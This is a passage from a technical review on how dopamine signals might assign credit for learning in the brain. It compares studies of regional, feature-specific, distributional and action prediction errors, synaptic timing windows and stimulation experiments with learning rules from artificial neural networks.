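In the dorsomedial (upper inner) striatum, by contrast, dopamine responded to a pattern on the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and only if the mouse had linked that pattern to a choice. It hardly responded to water, even in the first days, when the mouse had not yet learned a prediction that could cancel the response to a reward. So this signal is not a regional error of the kind in Artificial Dopamine, where every layer receives the same reward and subtracts its own prediction.

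### What the deep network needs

Liebana and colleagues built a small network to explain both the behavior and the dopamine. Its inputs are x_L and x_R, which equal 1 when the left or right pattern is present, and x₀, which always equals 1 and stands for everything that doesn't change between trials. Each input has its own hidden unit, which represents cortex, and the hidden units connect to two outputs, which represent the striatum's predictions for the two choices. For choice c, the prediction is

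Q_c = x₀w₀u_c₀ + x_Lw_Lu_cL + x_Rw_Ru_cR

where the w's are the weights into the hidden units, the u's are the weights out of them, and none can be negative. The first term is the constant pathway's prediction, and the other two together make up the pattern pathway's.

The model uses three errors. Each is the reward minus a prediction: the full one (δ_total), the pattern pathway's (δ_pattern) or the constant pathway's (δ_constant). For the left pattern, the updates are

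Δu_cL = αδ_pattern w_Lx_L

Δw_L = αδ_total u_cLx_L

Dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum corresponds to δ_pattern, so it trains the upper weights. A shared error is enough for them, as in any single layer. The lower weights need δ_total, which did not match the dopamine in either recorded region. They also need the outgoing weight u_cL, so the model assumes weight transport for its hidden layer. Liebana and colleagues speculate that areas they didn't record, such as the ventral striatum or frontal cortex, may carry the model's other errors.

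The total error is included because pathways that learn only from their own errors can together predict too much reward. Suppose the constant input and a pattern both precede a reward of 1 every time. Each pathway's own error reaches zero when that pathway predicts 1, but the two predictions then add up to 2. The total error is then −1, and it trains the lower layer to reduce the inputs until the sum is about 1. Artificial Dopamine avoids this problem by averaging its layers' predictions.

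The evidence for a second layer comes from how the mice learned. When Liebana and colleagues fixed the lower weights, the network no longer developed one-sided strategies or reproduced the early period when the mice's choices stayed at chance. Learning in the full network slows near saddle points, where the average weight update is almost zero even though better weights exist, so the network can keep a one-sided strategy for a long time.

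To see why, suppose the ignored pattern's weights are both 0.05 and the errors are those in the second row of the table.

| Weight | Error | Other factor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper (u) | 1.0 | Hidden activity, 0.05 | 0.05α |
| Lower (w) | 0.2 | Outgoing weight, 0.05 | 0.01α |
| Lower, without the outgoing weight | 0.2 | None | 0.2α |

Dopamine is strongest on these trials, yet the weights hardly change because the hidden unit that should learn is almost silent. If the lower layer learned from the broadcast error alone, its weight would change twenty times as fast and the network would soon start using the pattern. If the model correctly explains why mice get stuck, the strength of the upper synapses must affect learning in the lower ones, which does not happen with a plain broadcast. However, all the deep versions of the model follow exact gradients, and a different process, such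 as attention that increases with success, might hold mice back in the same way.

A deep network trained on a single total error reproduced the mice's behavior about as well as the one with three errors, so behavior alone doesn't show that the brain uses separate errors. The partial error describes the dopamine recordings better than the total error does, and stimulation experiments in the same study test whether the mice learn from it. The model's fit also depends on wiring the researchers chose. A network with every input connected to every hidden unit could not reproduce the data, but one with full connections only inside the pattern pathway could.

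### One error for each feature

A partial error might be specific to single neurons as well as to regions. According to The Transmitter, Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton, came to work on this idea after his collaborator Ben Engelhard brought him confusing recordings from the ventral tegmental area. Engelhard and his colleagues had imaged 303 dopamine neurons in 20 mice that ran down a virtual corridor, saw towers on both sides and had to turn toward the side with more. The neurons responded similarly to reward, but during the run the activity of some varied with the mouse's position, some with its viewing angle and some with the towers on one side.

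Daw, Engelhard and their collaborators explained this with a feature-specific model. It starts from the ordinary linear prediction, V = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where each xᵢ is one feature of the situation. In place of a single neuron type that subtracts the whole of V, each of N channels handles one feature:

δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ(γxᵢ′ − xᵢ)

The N errors add up to the classic TD error. Suppose there are two features, with γ = 1. A tower appears on the left and raises the first feature, which has a weight of 0.3, from 0 to 1. The second feature is position, which has a weight of 0.2 and moves from 0.5 to 0.6. The first channel's error is 0.3 and the second's is 0.02, so the tower seems to excite one neuron and not the other. If a reward of 1 then ends the trial, each channel receives half of it, so both neurons respond, with errors of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38.

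The model predicts that a left tower should excite a neuron more when the left side is already ahead, because the tower then raises the chance of a correct turn. When the right side is ahead, the same tower lowers that chance. A simple response to towers would not depend on which side is ahead. The researchers found the predicted difference in neurons that responded to towers on one side.

How useful the model is for a learning network depends on whether dopamine from different channels mixes after release. If it mixes completely in the striatum, every synapse receives the sum, which is the classic shared error, and the differences between midbrain neurons don't lead synapses to learn different things. If the channels stay separate, each group of synapses learns from its own partial error. Blocking experiments could test this, since cues in separate channels should no longer block each other.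 But even separate channels divide the error by input feature, at the layer where the features already exist. The model doesn't explain how lower layers learn to compute those features, and in the researchers' simulation backpropagation had already trained those layers.

The dorsomedial striatum offers some support for the model. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) describes visual responses in the dopamine neurons that project there and notes that they fit a channel with visual input from that part of the striatum. The responses could also come from the superior colliculus, a visual area of the midbrain. Liebana and colleagues, by contrast, saw no dorsomedial response to their patterns in the first days, perhaps because the patterns didn't yet stand out.

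### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

Dopamine neurons can also differ in how strongly they respond to good and bad surprises. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, proposed that this variety lets the neurons learn the whole range of possible rewards, where the classic model learns only the average. The idea came from artificial agents. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning in the Brain*, derive it from a small change to the usual rule. Each predictor i has one learning rate for positive errors, α⁺, and another for negative ones, α⁻:

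Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + α⁺δᵢ if δᵢ is positive, and Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + α⁻δᵢ if it is negative

Suppose a reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A predictor stops moving, on average, when its upward and downward steps balance, at α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻). The table gives three such predictors and their errors for three outcomes. The experimenter inserts the middle outcome, 0.6, as a test.

| Predictor | α⁺ | α⁻ | Prediction | Error for 0 | Error for 0.6 | Error for 1 |
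|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.35 | +0.75 |
| Neutral | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| Optimistic | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.15 | +0.25 |

The reward of 0.6 produces a positive error if the prediction is pessimistic and a negative error if it is optimistic. Each neuron should therefore have its own reversal point, the size of reward at which its response changes from a dip to a burst, and neurons that weight positive errors more heavily should have higher reversal points.

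Dabney and colleagues tested this on recordings of single neurons in the ventral tegmental area of mice. According to *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, they found that the neurons varied in their reversal points and in how they weighted positive and negative errors, that these two properties were correlated, and that they could reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' responses. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* describes similar diversity in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex. This diversity held across different stimulus features, so it wasn't a by-product of neurons preferring different stimuli.

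These errors all concern the same quantity. They agree in sign except when the outcome is middling, and none depends on what a hidden unit contributes to the prediction. The version of Artificial Dopamine that learned ten levels of outcome did no better than the original. However, each error in the table would average zero if it were multiplied by its own learning rate, so these errors might still serve as extra signals for the decorrelation rule of Uzun and colleagues.

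### Different targets, and perhaps one broad signal

If optimism varies from region to region, regional errors and distributional coding could be two descriptions of the same thing. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, recorded 52 dopamine neurons one at a time in 30 mice that had learned to expect a reward two seconds after a tone began, and labeled each neuron to confirm its type and position. Firing tracked reward in 16 neurons, licking in 17, the tone in 9 and other movements in 8. Some neurons tracked more than one of these, and 20 tracked none.

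Neurons in the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra behaved almost identically. Avvisati and colleagues found clearer groups when they sorted the neurons by their probable target in the striatum, which they inferred from each neuron's position and the proteins it made. Neurons that probably project to the outer striatum increased their firing at the reward, although the tone fully predicted it, while the ten that probably project to the dorsomedial striatum did not. Similarly, dopamine axons recorded in four mice responded strongly to the predicted reward in the two outer regions and negligibly in the dorsomedial striatum and the core of the nucleus accumbens.

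Avvisati and colleagues interpret the outer regions as pessimistic. In their simulations, predictors fitted to those neurons consistently underestimated rewards. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions* also found that signals in the striatum resembled TD errors with a bias specific to each region. The signals in the dorsolateral striatum had low reversal points, as expected of pessimistic neurons.

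The basic distributional theory, however, has trouble explaining a response to a fully predicted reward. If the reward always comes and is always the same size, every predictor in the table, optimistic or pessimistic, would settle on the same value. Something else must keep the error above zero, such as uncertainty about the timing or a prediction that leaves out part of the available information. The dorsomedial result is ambiguous too. In trained mice, the lack of a response to reward could be a fully canceled prediction error, but Liebana and colleagues found no response in that region even before their mice had learned anything.

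Fiber recordings also can't distinguish a region with its own signal from one where two kinds of axon run side by side. *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum* (Matias, 2025), an abstract from the computational neuroscience conference COSYNE, tries to tell them apart. Recordings from many fibers picked up reward prediction errors throughout the striatum, but responses to unpleasant puffs of air differed between regions. The team then recorded single midbrain neurons and identified where each one projected. The neurons with pure reward prediction errors projected to the lateral shell of the nucleus accumbens and broadly across the striatum, and they varied in optimism as the theory predicts. The abstract doesn't report the number of animals.

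A common reward error reaching the whole striatum, with other signals added in particular places, would reconcile much of the conflicting evidence. But the reward error itself would then vary less between regions, making it less like the errors in Artificial Dopamine, where each layer has its own.

### Errors about food, cues and actions

Different dopamine neurons may signal errors for different types of reward. A hungry animal and a thirsty one should value the same food differently, and Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain keeps a separate value and a separate TD error for each type of reward. The animal then adds up the values, weighted by its current needs. They tested this by reanalyzing the only published recordings they knew of with distinct reward types, which covered 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey. Some neurons responded most to pictures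 that predicted juice, and others to pictures that predicted banana, though Millidge and colleagues stress that the sample is small. In a network, such errors could train separate units for each type of reward, but all the units for food would still share a single error.

Dopamine also responds to prediction errors unrelated to reward. Before introducing any food, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, played pairs of neutral cues to 14 rats, with cue A always before B and cue C always before D. All four cues at first caused a burst of dopamine in both the nucleus accumbens core and the dorsomedial striatum, and these bursts faded with repetition. The bursts to B and D, which A and C predicted, faded faster and further.

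The response could have faded simply because the cues became familiar, so Costa and colleagues ran two further tests, recording only in the accumbens. In five rats, they reversed the order of the cues after training. The response to B and D, which had almost disappeared, returned as soon as these cues came first. In six other rats, they swapped the partners, so that A came before D and C before B, and the response also returned. The rats had therefore learned which cue followed which, and dopamine responded when the cues broke that pattern.

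Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, similarly found that neurons in the rat ventral tegmental area fired more when the rat got extra drops of a drink and when the flavor changed.

Errors about neutral events could help train hidden layers, because an animal can check its sensory predictions all the time, not only when rewards arrive. But a rise in dopamine after a surprising cue indicates only when the surprise occurred, not which cue the rat should have expected or whether a given unit should become more or less active. A population of neurons might carry that information, with different neurons for different cues, but a fiber that averages over many axons can't show whether it does.

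The clearest regional contrast is between the ventral striatum and the tail of the striatum, its rear part. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. They recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum in ten mice and in the ventral striatum in seven. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose with reward and dipped without it. Dopamine in the tail hardly responded to the outcome but rose when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the recorded half of the brain.

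A response to movement isn't necessarily an error. Greenstreet and colleagues argue that this one is an action prediction error, the difference between the action the mouse takes and how strongly the situation led the brain to expect that action. If the expectation for a choice is 0.2 early in training, the error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Once the mouse almost always makes that choice after that sound, the expectation might be 0.9 and the error 0.1. Several observations fit:

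| Test | Tail of the striatum | Ventral striatum |
|---|---|---|
| Over the course of learning | Response to the movement fell | Response to the cue grew, after an early drop |
| Same sound and same choice as before | Smaller response | Larger response |
| Unfamiliar noise in place of the usual sound | Larger response | Smaller response |
| Reward larger or smaller than expected | No significant change | Changed as a reward prediction error would |

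Changes in the speed and angle of the movement did not account for the fall during learning. The regression on cues, choices and outcomes explained a median of only 5.5% of the variation in the tail's signal over a session, compared with 31.3% in the ventral striatum.

Unlike a reward error, an action error trains a region to reproduce whatever the animal did, good or bad, so it cannot find the better choice by itself. Greenstreet and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. An action error does distribute information more finely than a shared reward error, because each half of the brain responds to movements toward the opposite side, giving the error two components, one for each direction. But the units within each half still share one signal.

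Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, argue that action prediction errors don't need a separate system. In their theory, dopamine serves to maximize reward minus a penalty for departing from habitual behavior. The penalty produces an action prediction error when the learner looks several steps ahead. The same framework accounts for responses to threats, which other groups have recorded in the tail of the striatum. Their evidence comes from simulations. If they are right, recordings that look like two kinds of error could reflect a single objective.

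### Different time horizons and forgetting

Regions that predict the same reward from the same cues could still discount future rewards at different rates. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) models many small learners working in parallel, each with its own discount factor and value estimates. For a reward of 1 that comes five steps after a cue, a learner with γ = 0.9 gives the cue a value of 0.59, while one with γ = 0.5 gives it only 0.03. Two regions with these discount factors would respond very differently to the cue but identically to an unexpected reward.

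Forgetting can have similar effects. In *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (Kato and Morita, 2025), every learned value shrinks by a fraction κ at each step. The simplest simulation has five states in a row, with a reward of 1 at the end, a learning rate of 0.15 and no discounting. Without decay, the errors at all five states shrink to zero as the agent learns. With κ = 0.01, learning has to keep replacing what decay removes, so the errors settle at about 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.19 and 0.26 from the first state to the last. Dopamine would thus ramp up toward a reward the animal fully expects, as some recordings show.

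Kato and Morita then connect two circuits, a medial one that forgets and a lateral one that doesn't:

δ_M = r + γV_M(s′) − V_M(s)

δ_L = γ[½V_L(s′) + ½V_M(s′)] − V_L(s)

The lateral circuit never receives the reward. It learns from values the medial circuit has already found, ten times more slowly than the medial circuit does. After a rest as long as 200 trials, the medial values fall to less than a ten-thousandth of what they were, but the lateral values remain. Similarly, other researchers found that in monkeys, neurons in the head of the caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum, learned values within a session and lost them by the next day, while neurons in its tail learned slowly and kept them.

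The two errors are strictly regional, and one region trains another without backpropagation, but the errors train values and not the hidden units behind them. Kato and Morita made no new recordings, and they found no demonstration that the synapses in question decay. The tail recordings of Greenstreet and colleagues, which show hardly any response to reward, fit the lateral circuit. The dorsal recordings of Liebana and colleagues don't fit a simple gradient from the middle outward, because the outer site responded strongly to reward and the inner one did not.

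### One recording, several explanations

The hardest problem is that very different mechanisms can produce the same dopamine trace. For example, more than one mechanism could explain why dopamine in some region still rises by about a quarter of its usual amount when an expected reward arrives.

| Explanation | Why the error remains | Experiment that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | The region's cues support a prediction of only 0.75 | Add a cue that the region does use |
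| Pessimism | Rewards vary, and the region weighs bad surprises more | Make the reward certain, which should remove the response |
| Decay | Values fade between trials | Lengthen the gap between trials |
| A different outcome | The region also responds to something else, such as movement | Give the same reward without the movement |

The error gets closer to the units that caused it only under the first of these explanations, and even then some other mechanism must divide it among the units within a region. Under pessimism or decay, every unit in the region would get the same, slightly distorted error.

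Direct evidence that dopamine carries a hidden unit's own part in the error would have to show neighboring cells of the same type receiving signals of opposite sign on the same trial, depending on whether each cell's activity raised or lowered the prediction. No recording described here could detect that, because optical fibers average over thousands of release sites, and electrodes in the midbrain register when a dopamine neuron fires but not which cells its dopamine reaches.

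## Interventions: what happens when dopamine or its inputs are manipulated

Recordings can show that dopamine rises while an animal learns, but not that the rise causes the learning. To test causation, experimenters have triggered or blocked dopamine and observed the effects at single synapses, in the loop between the striatum and the midbrain, and in freely moving animals.

### Two seconds at the synapse

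In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity* (2014), Sho Yagishita and colleagues tested how the timing of dopamine affects single spines on direct-pathway medium spiny neurons of the nucleus accumbens core. They used one light to release glutamate, the transmitter that cortical fibres use, at a chosen spine, and another to make dopamine fibres release dopamine. Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues detail the protocol in *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (2020). The experimenters paired glutamate with three impulses in the receiving cell, ten times in one second, then triggered ten pulses of dopamine release over about a third of a second.

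The pairing alone changed nothing, and neither did dopamine that arrived at the same moment as the pairing. When dopamine came between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the glutamate, the spine grew and the synapse became stronger. Later dopamine had no effect.

This is good evidence for a three-factor rule with an eligibility trace, though the trace differs from the one in TD(λ), which is strongest at the moment of activity. The synapse's trace starts at zero, builds up after a short delay and is gone within a few seconds.

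Urakubo and colleagues trace the window to the enzyme AC1, which becomes fully active only when calcium and dopamine signals reach it together. Calcium enters the spine during the pairing and acts on AC1 slowly, while dopamine acts quickly through the D1 receptor. Active AC1 starts a chain of reactions that enlarges the spine, and drugs that block AC1 or the next steps in the chain prevent this. In a thin branch or spine, other enzymes quickly clear the signal AC1 produces, so the window closes after about two seconds. The signal lasts longer in the much larger cell body.

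Indirect-pathway cells respond to the opposite signal, a dip in dopamine. Dopamine inhibits the enzyme AC1 through these cells' D2 receptors, so a dip frees AC1 and lets a recently active synapse grow. In slice experiments, a dip of only 0.4 seconds was enough. Mice that learn that one tone predicts a reward at first respond to other tones too, and dips then help them tell the tones apart. Dips played no part when mice learned that a tone had stopped predicting reward.

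These results are hard to reconcile with the simulations of Ejdrup and colleagues, in which a full second without dopamine firing barely changed the number of occupied D2 receptors. Urakubo and colleagues' model starts from a much higher resting dopamine level, 500 nanomolar, and lets it fall to zero, whereas the receptor occupancies that Ejdrup and colleagues calculated correspond to resting levels of a few tens of nanomolar at most. Dips can therefore act on D2 receptors in tissue, but how well they do so in a living animal depends on the resting dopamine level, which remains in dispute.

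A cell's type thus determines the sign of its response to dopamine, but the experiments don't identify the other information each cell would need for credit assignment. Two direct-pathway cells with the same pairing and the same dopamine should strengthen their synapses equally, even if one raises the brain's prediction of reward and the other lowers it. Artificial Dopamine and node perturbation would both need a trace that stores more than the activity on the two sides of the synapse. Yagishita and colleagues made the cells fire by injecting current, so their protocol could not show whether a synapse distinguishes an unusual burst of activity from an expected one, as node perturbation requires.

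The timing rule may hold outside the accumbens. Urakubo and colleagues cite a similar two-second window in the dorsomedial striatum, and a comparable form of plasticity in the visual cortex that depends on serotonin or norepinephrine instead of dopamine. The cortical result matters for deep networks because cortical cells are the obvious candidates for hidden units upstream of the striatum.

### A temporal difference built into the circuit

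In the standard picture, the striatum's prediction feeds back into the error, so synapses that dopamine has strengthened should change later dopamine signals. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) tested both halves of this loop in mice in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*.

For the first half, they replaced the reward with a pulse of light that stimulated dopamine axons in the lateral nucleus accumbens. The light followed one odor on 75% of trials and never followed another. The team adjusted the light for each mouse so that it released about as much dopamine as a drop of water did. Over days of training, dopamine began to rise at the odor paired with light and to dip when the expected stimulation did not come, as a TD error would. Both effects were small, about 5% of the response to an unexpected drop of water.

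Direct-pathway cells in the accumbens gradually responded more to the first odor, while indirect-pathway cells did not. Recordings from the dorsal striatum of the same mice, outside the region where dopamine was released, showed no such difference between the odors. Dopamine released in one region can therefore train that region and leave another unchanged, which any learning scheme with regional errors requires.

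For the second half, Campbell and colleagues skipped learning altogether. In untrained mice, they drove direct-pathway cells in the accumbens with seven patterns of light, including steady trains and rising and falling ramps, and recorded the dopamine that resulted. If these cells carry the value prediction V, the TD error in continuous time is

δ(t) = dV/dt + ln(γ)·V

where γ is now the discount per second. With γ = 1 the second term vanishes and the error is simply the rate of change of V. With γ below 1, ln γ is negative, so a value that stays high without paying off produces a lasting negative error. The table shows what the formula gives for a value between 0 and 1, using γ = 0.53, which is what the team estimated from the dopamine neurons.

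| Activity of direct-pathway cells | Error if γ = 1 | Error if γ = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| Switches on | Burst | Burst |
| Stays at 1 | 0 | −0.63 |
| Switches off | Dip | Dip |
| Rises from 0 to 1 over two seconds | +0.5 throughout | From +0.5 down to −0.13 |
| Falls from 1 to 0 over two seconds | −0.5 throughout | From −1.13 up to −0.5 |

Dopamine followed the right-hand column. It jumped when stimulation began, settled below its resting level during steady stimulation, and dipped when stimulation ended. The stronger the stimulation, the lower it settled. A model with one such differencing step explained 81% of the variation in held-out dopamine measurements. Removing the step made the predictions worse, and adding more steps did not improve them. Fixing γ at 1 also made the fit worse.

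The initial burst is surprising because direct-pathway cells inhibit their targets. It began within 50 milliseconds, and Campbell and colleagues think it happens because the cells silence other neurons that normally inhibit dopamine neurons. A slower inhibition follows. The balance between the fast excitation and the slow inhibition would set γ, so an animal's patience could depend partly on the wiring of this loop.

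They also tested the loop with real rewards. Injecting muscimol, which silences neurons, into the lateral accumbens greatly increased the dopamine response to water predicted by an odor, but not to unexpected water. It also weakened the response to the odor. The accumbens must therefore supply part of the prediction that dopamine neurons subtract from the reward.

The team then repeated the stimulation in the dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum, and all three regions produced the same two-phase response. The estimated γ was closer to 1 in the two dorsal regions, but the differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the regions predict over different time horizons. Each region appears to have the machinery for computing a temporal difference. But a regional error like the one in Artificial Dopamine also requires each region's prediction to reach mainly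 its own dopamine neurons, and finding the same response shape in all three regions doesn't establish that.

The experiment is encouraging for credit assignment within a region. If more activity in any direct-pathway cell raises the predicted value, a shared error has the right sign for all of them, as in the all-positive networks of Clark and colleagues. But Campbell and colleagues stimulated many cells together, so the experiment shows only the combined effect. They cite another study in which direct-pathway cells of the accumbens excited or inhibited dopamine neurons depending on where the cells' axons went. Those opposite effects might be the two phases of a single calculation, or the cells might differ in the sign of their contribution.

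### Rewarding a chosen movement

Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, asked how an animal learns which of its own movements led to a burst of dopamine. Mice wearing wireless motion sensors wandered around an open box while a computer sorted their movements into about 35 actions. The researchers chose one action as the target. Each time a mouse performed it, a light stimulated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area for 0.6 seconds, releasing about as much dopamine as a taste of sugar does. Fifteen mice had light-sensitive dopamine neurons, and ten control mice did not.

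The target action became more frequent after only 10 to 15 stimulations. At first, similar actions also became more frequent, while very different ones became rarer. Over three days of sessions, the similar actions became less frequent and the target came to dominate. The early rise in similar actions was not due to the computer misidentifying them as the target, because it stimulated after the wrong action only about once in 98,000 triggers. When the researchers switched the stimulation to a different action, the mice learned the new one and the old one returned to its original frequency.

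Actions during the stimulation and in the 1.2 seconds before it also became more frequent, but those that usually came afterward did not. This matches the backward-looking window in the slice experiments.

The early spread to similar actions would be expected if similar actions share striatal cells, as Tang and colleagues suggest. A toy example shows how a single shared error can then narrow credit to the target action. The target action activates cell groups a and b, a similar action activates b and c, and each action's predicted value is the sum of its two groups' weights. The target action brings a reward of 1, the similar action brings nothing, and the learning rate is 0.25.

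| Action performed | Shared error | Value of target | Value of similar action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 |
| Target | +1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Similar | −0.25 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Target | +0.56 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Similar | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| After many rounds | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the example, the similar action gains value at first because it shares group b, then loses value each time the mouse tries it without reward. This loss requires negative errors after the similar action. In the experiment, those errors would have to come from natural dips in dopamine, because the light only added dopamine. Tang and colleagues did not establish that such dips occurred.

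In a second, harder experiment, mice received the stimulation only when they performed one target action and later a second, with any other actions allowed in between. Of 15 mice, 14 learned the sequence. Mice whose two actions had originally been far apart in time took longer, and they tended to improve suddenly once the typical gap fell below two to four seconds. These slower mice assigned credit to the second action, which was closer in time to the dopamine, before assigning it to the first.

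Tang and colleagues explain this order by the short window. Once the second action became frequent, the first more often happened to occur within a few seconds of the dopamine. Ordinary TD learning would also credit the last action first, so the order of learning doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The stimulation excited dopamine neurons as a group, and the mice still found the right action. This is the strongest behavioral evidence that a broadcast can solve a credit problem, but the problem is easy because one layer of weights, on cells that already represent the actions, is enough to solve it in the toy example. Tang and colleagues also measured behavior, not changes in synapses or cells. They point out that a mouse does less in an empty box than in a natural setting, where the speed and precision of learning might differ.

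### Learning backward from the reward

Some researchers think dopamine doesn't carry a TD error. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), a theory in which an animal looks back from each reward and learns what usually came before it.

Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and juice follows ten of those tones, but juice never comes without the tone. Looking forward, the tone predicts juice only 10% of the time. Looking backward, the tone came before 100% of the juice. The animal stores the backward figure and converts it when it needs a prediction, using Bayes' rule:

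P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* describes the learning step. Each cue leaves a fading memory trace. The animal learns the cue's association with reward by taking the trace's average strength at moments of reward and subtracting its average strength at all times. If a tone's trace averages 0.9 when juice arrives and 0.2 overall, the association is 0.7. Dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to look back at the cues that came before it.

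The theory predicts that if the tone keeps sounding but the juice stops, P(reward) falls to zero and the animal stops responding. The backward memory should remain, because it changes only when a reward arrives. Erasing it would require giving the animal rewards without the tone.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mice that had learned that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar water half the time. Groups of these mice then had different experiences before the original rule returned.

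| What happened to tone A | Dopamine at rewards after tone B | Relearning about tone A |
|---|---|---|
| A without reward | No rewards given | Fast |
| A without reward, mixed with B trials that were sometimes rewarded | Normal | Slow |
| The same mixture | Suppressed with light for 5 seconds | Fast |
| A without reward for five days, then only B trials | Normal | Slow |

In the second group, relearning was as slow as the original learning, and 40% of the mice never responded to tone A again. Rewards that came without tone A seem to have erased the mice's memory of it, and blocking dopamine at those rewards protected that memory. Simple TD learning with one value per tone doesn't explain these results, because tone A's value would fall to zero in every group.

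More elaborate versions of prediction-error theory assume that the animal infers a hidden change of context and keeps a separate memory for each context. One such model reproduced the results of the first two groups but not the effect of suppressing dopamine. The fourth group's results are harder for any model of this kind to explain, because its mice had already stopped responding to tone A, under the same conditions as the first group, before they received the rewards that apparently erased the memory.

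The evidence from contingency experiments is more disputed. Qian and colleagues found that unsignaled rewards weaken a cue's association more than rewards signaled by a different cue, and argued that this favors forward prediction. Jeong and colleagues reply that mice partly treat two cues for the same reward as one, so signaled rewards temporarily preserve the original cue's association. Their theory fits both sets of data with this assumption, but neither theory does so without an added assumption. Jeong and colleagues also cite work by Burwell and colleagues, in which removing the dopamine dip at an omitted reward made mice stop responding sooner. In prediction-error theories, the dip drives this unlearning, so removing it should have kept the mice responding longer.

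The theory also predicts that an animal should learn from each reward in proportion to the time between rewards. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports this scaling in experiments.

Campbell and colleagues present their hardwired circuit as a counterpoint to such challenges. The two findings can both be true, because a circuit might compute a temporal difference while the synapses that receive the dopamine use it mainly as a signal to update. The choice between the theories matters less for credit assignment than it might seem. Backward learning determines which earlier event gets credit for a reward, but every hidden unit that responded to the tone would still get the same signal.

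### Dopamine as a learning rate

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, give dopamine a different role. In their model, another signal carries the error, and dopamine sets how much the animal learns from it. In simplified form, a weight changes by

Δw = β × E × e

where β is the dopamine signal, E is the difference between the animal's performance and what it expected, and e is an eligibility trace.

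Thirsty mice were trained to expect sweetened water one second after a tone. They got better at collecting it by licking in advance and reacting faster. The mice with the largest dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials ended up licking in advance the least, which is unexpected if a larger response means a stronger teaching signal.

The main experiment was designed to test whether extra dopamine changes the learning rate or the error. On trials when a mouse licks in advance, it is already doing nearly as well as it can, so most surprises are bad and the error, E, tends to be negative. Suppose E is −0.2. If extra dopamine doubles the learning rate, the update doubles to −0.4 and the mouse should lick less in future. If it instead adds 0.5 to the error, the update becomes +0.3 and the mouse should lick more.

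Coddington and colleagues roughly doubled the natural dopamine response to water in two groups of mice. Mice that got the extra dopamine only on trials when they licked before the water came ended up licking less, while mice that got it only on trials when they didn't ended up licking more. Of the five models the researchers compared, only the learning-rate model matched both results.

Repeating the first condition with much stronger stimulation reversed the effect, and the mice licked more, as though the dopamine were now acting as an error signal. Another test paired a flash of light with dopamine stimulation. After five sessions, ten mice given reward-sized stimulation showed no dopamine response to the flash, but seven others given stimulation about five times as large as the reward response did. Many earlier experiments used long, strong stimulation, so their results may not reflect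 what natural dopamine does.

Campbell and colleagues found a learned response to an odor after reward-sized stimulation, but the effect was very small and they trained mice for up to 30 days. The two studies may therefore differ mainly in the amount of training and the smallest response they could detect. Tang and colleagues used a 0.6-second pulse, slightly longer than the strong pulses of Coddington and colleagues, but they compared the dopamine it released with the amount released by a natural reward.

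Unlike the other accounts, the learning-rate model has hidden units that learn. A recurrent network controls advance licking, and its internal connections change by a form of node perturbation. The broadcast still has to include a signed error, E, but dopamine no longer carries it, so some other signal must reach every synapse. Coddington and colleagues did not identify that signal or measure the connections that the model changes. Their experiments test how dopamine affects behavior, and the hidden layer is one way to explain the results.

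### Associations and maps

Other experiments suggest that dopamine supports learning about more than value. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned relationships between events. The rats linked the cues to the events that followed, whether those were rewards or neutral cues, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine*, a 2021 review, similarly reports that dopamine neurons help rats learn that one neutral cue follows another.

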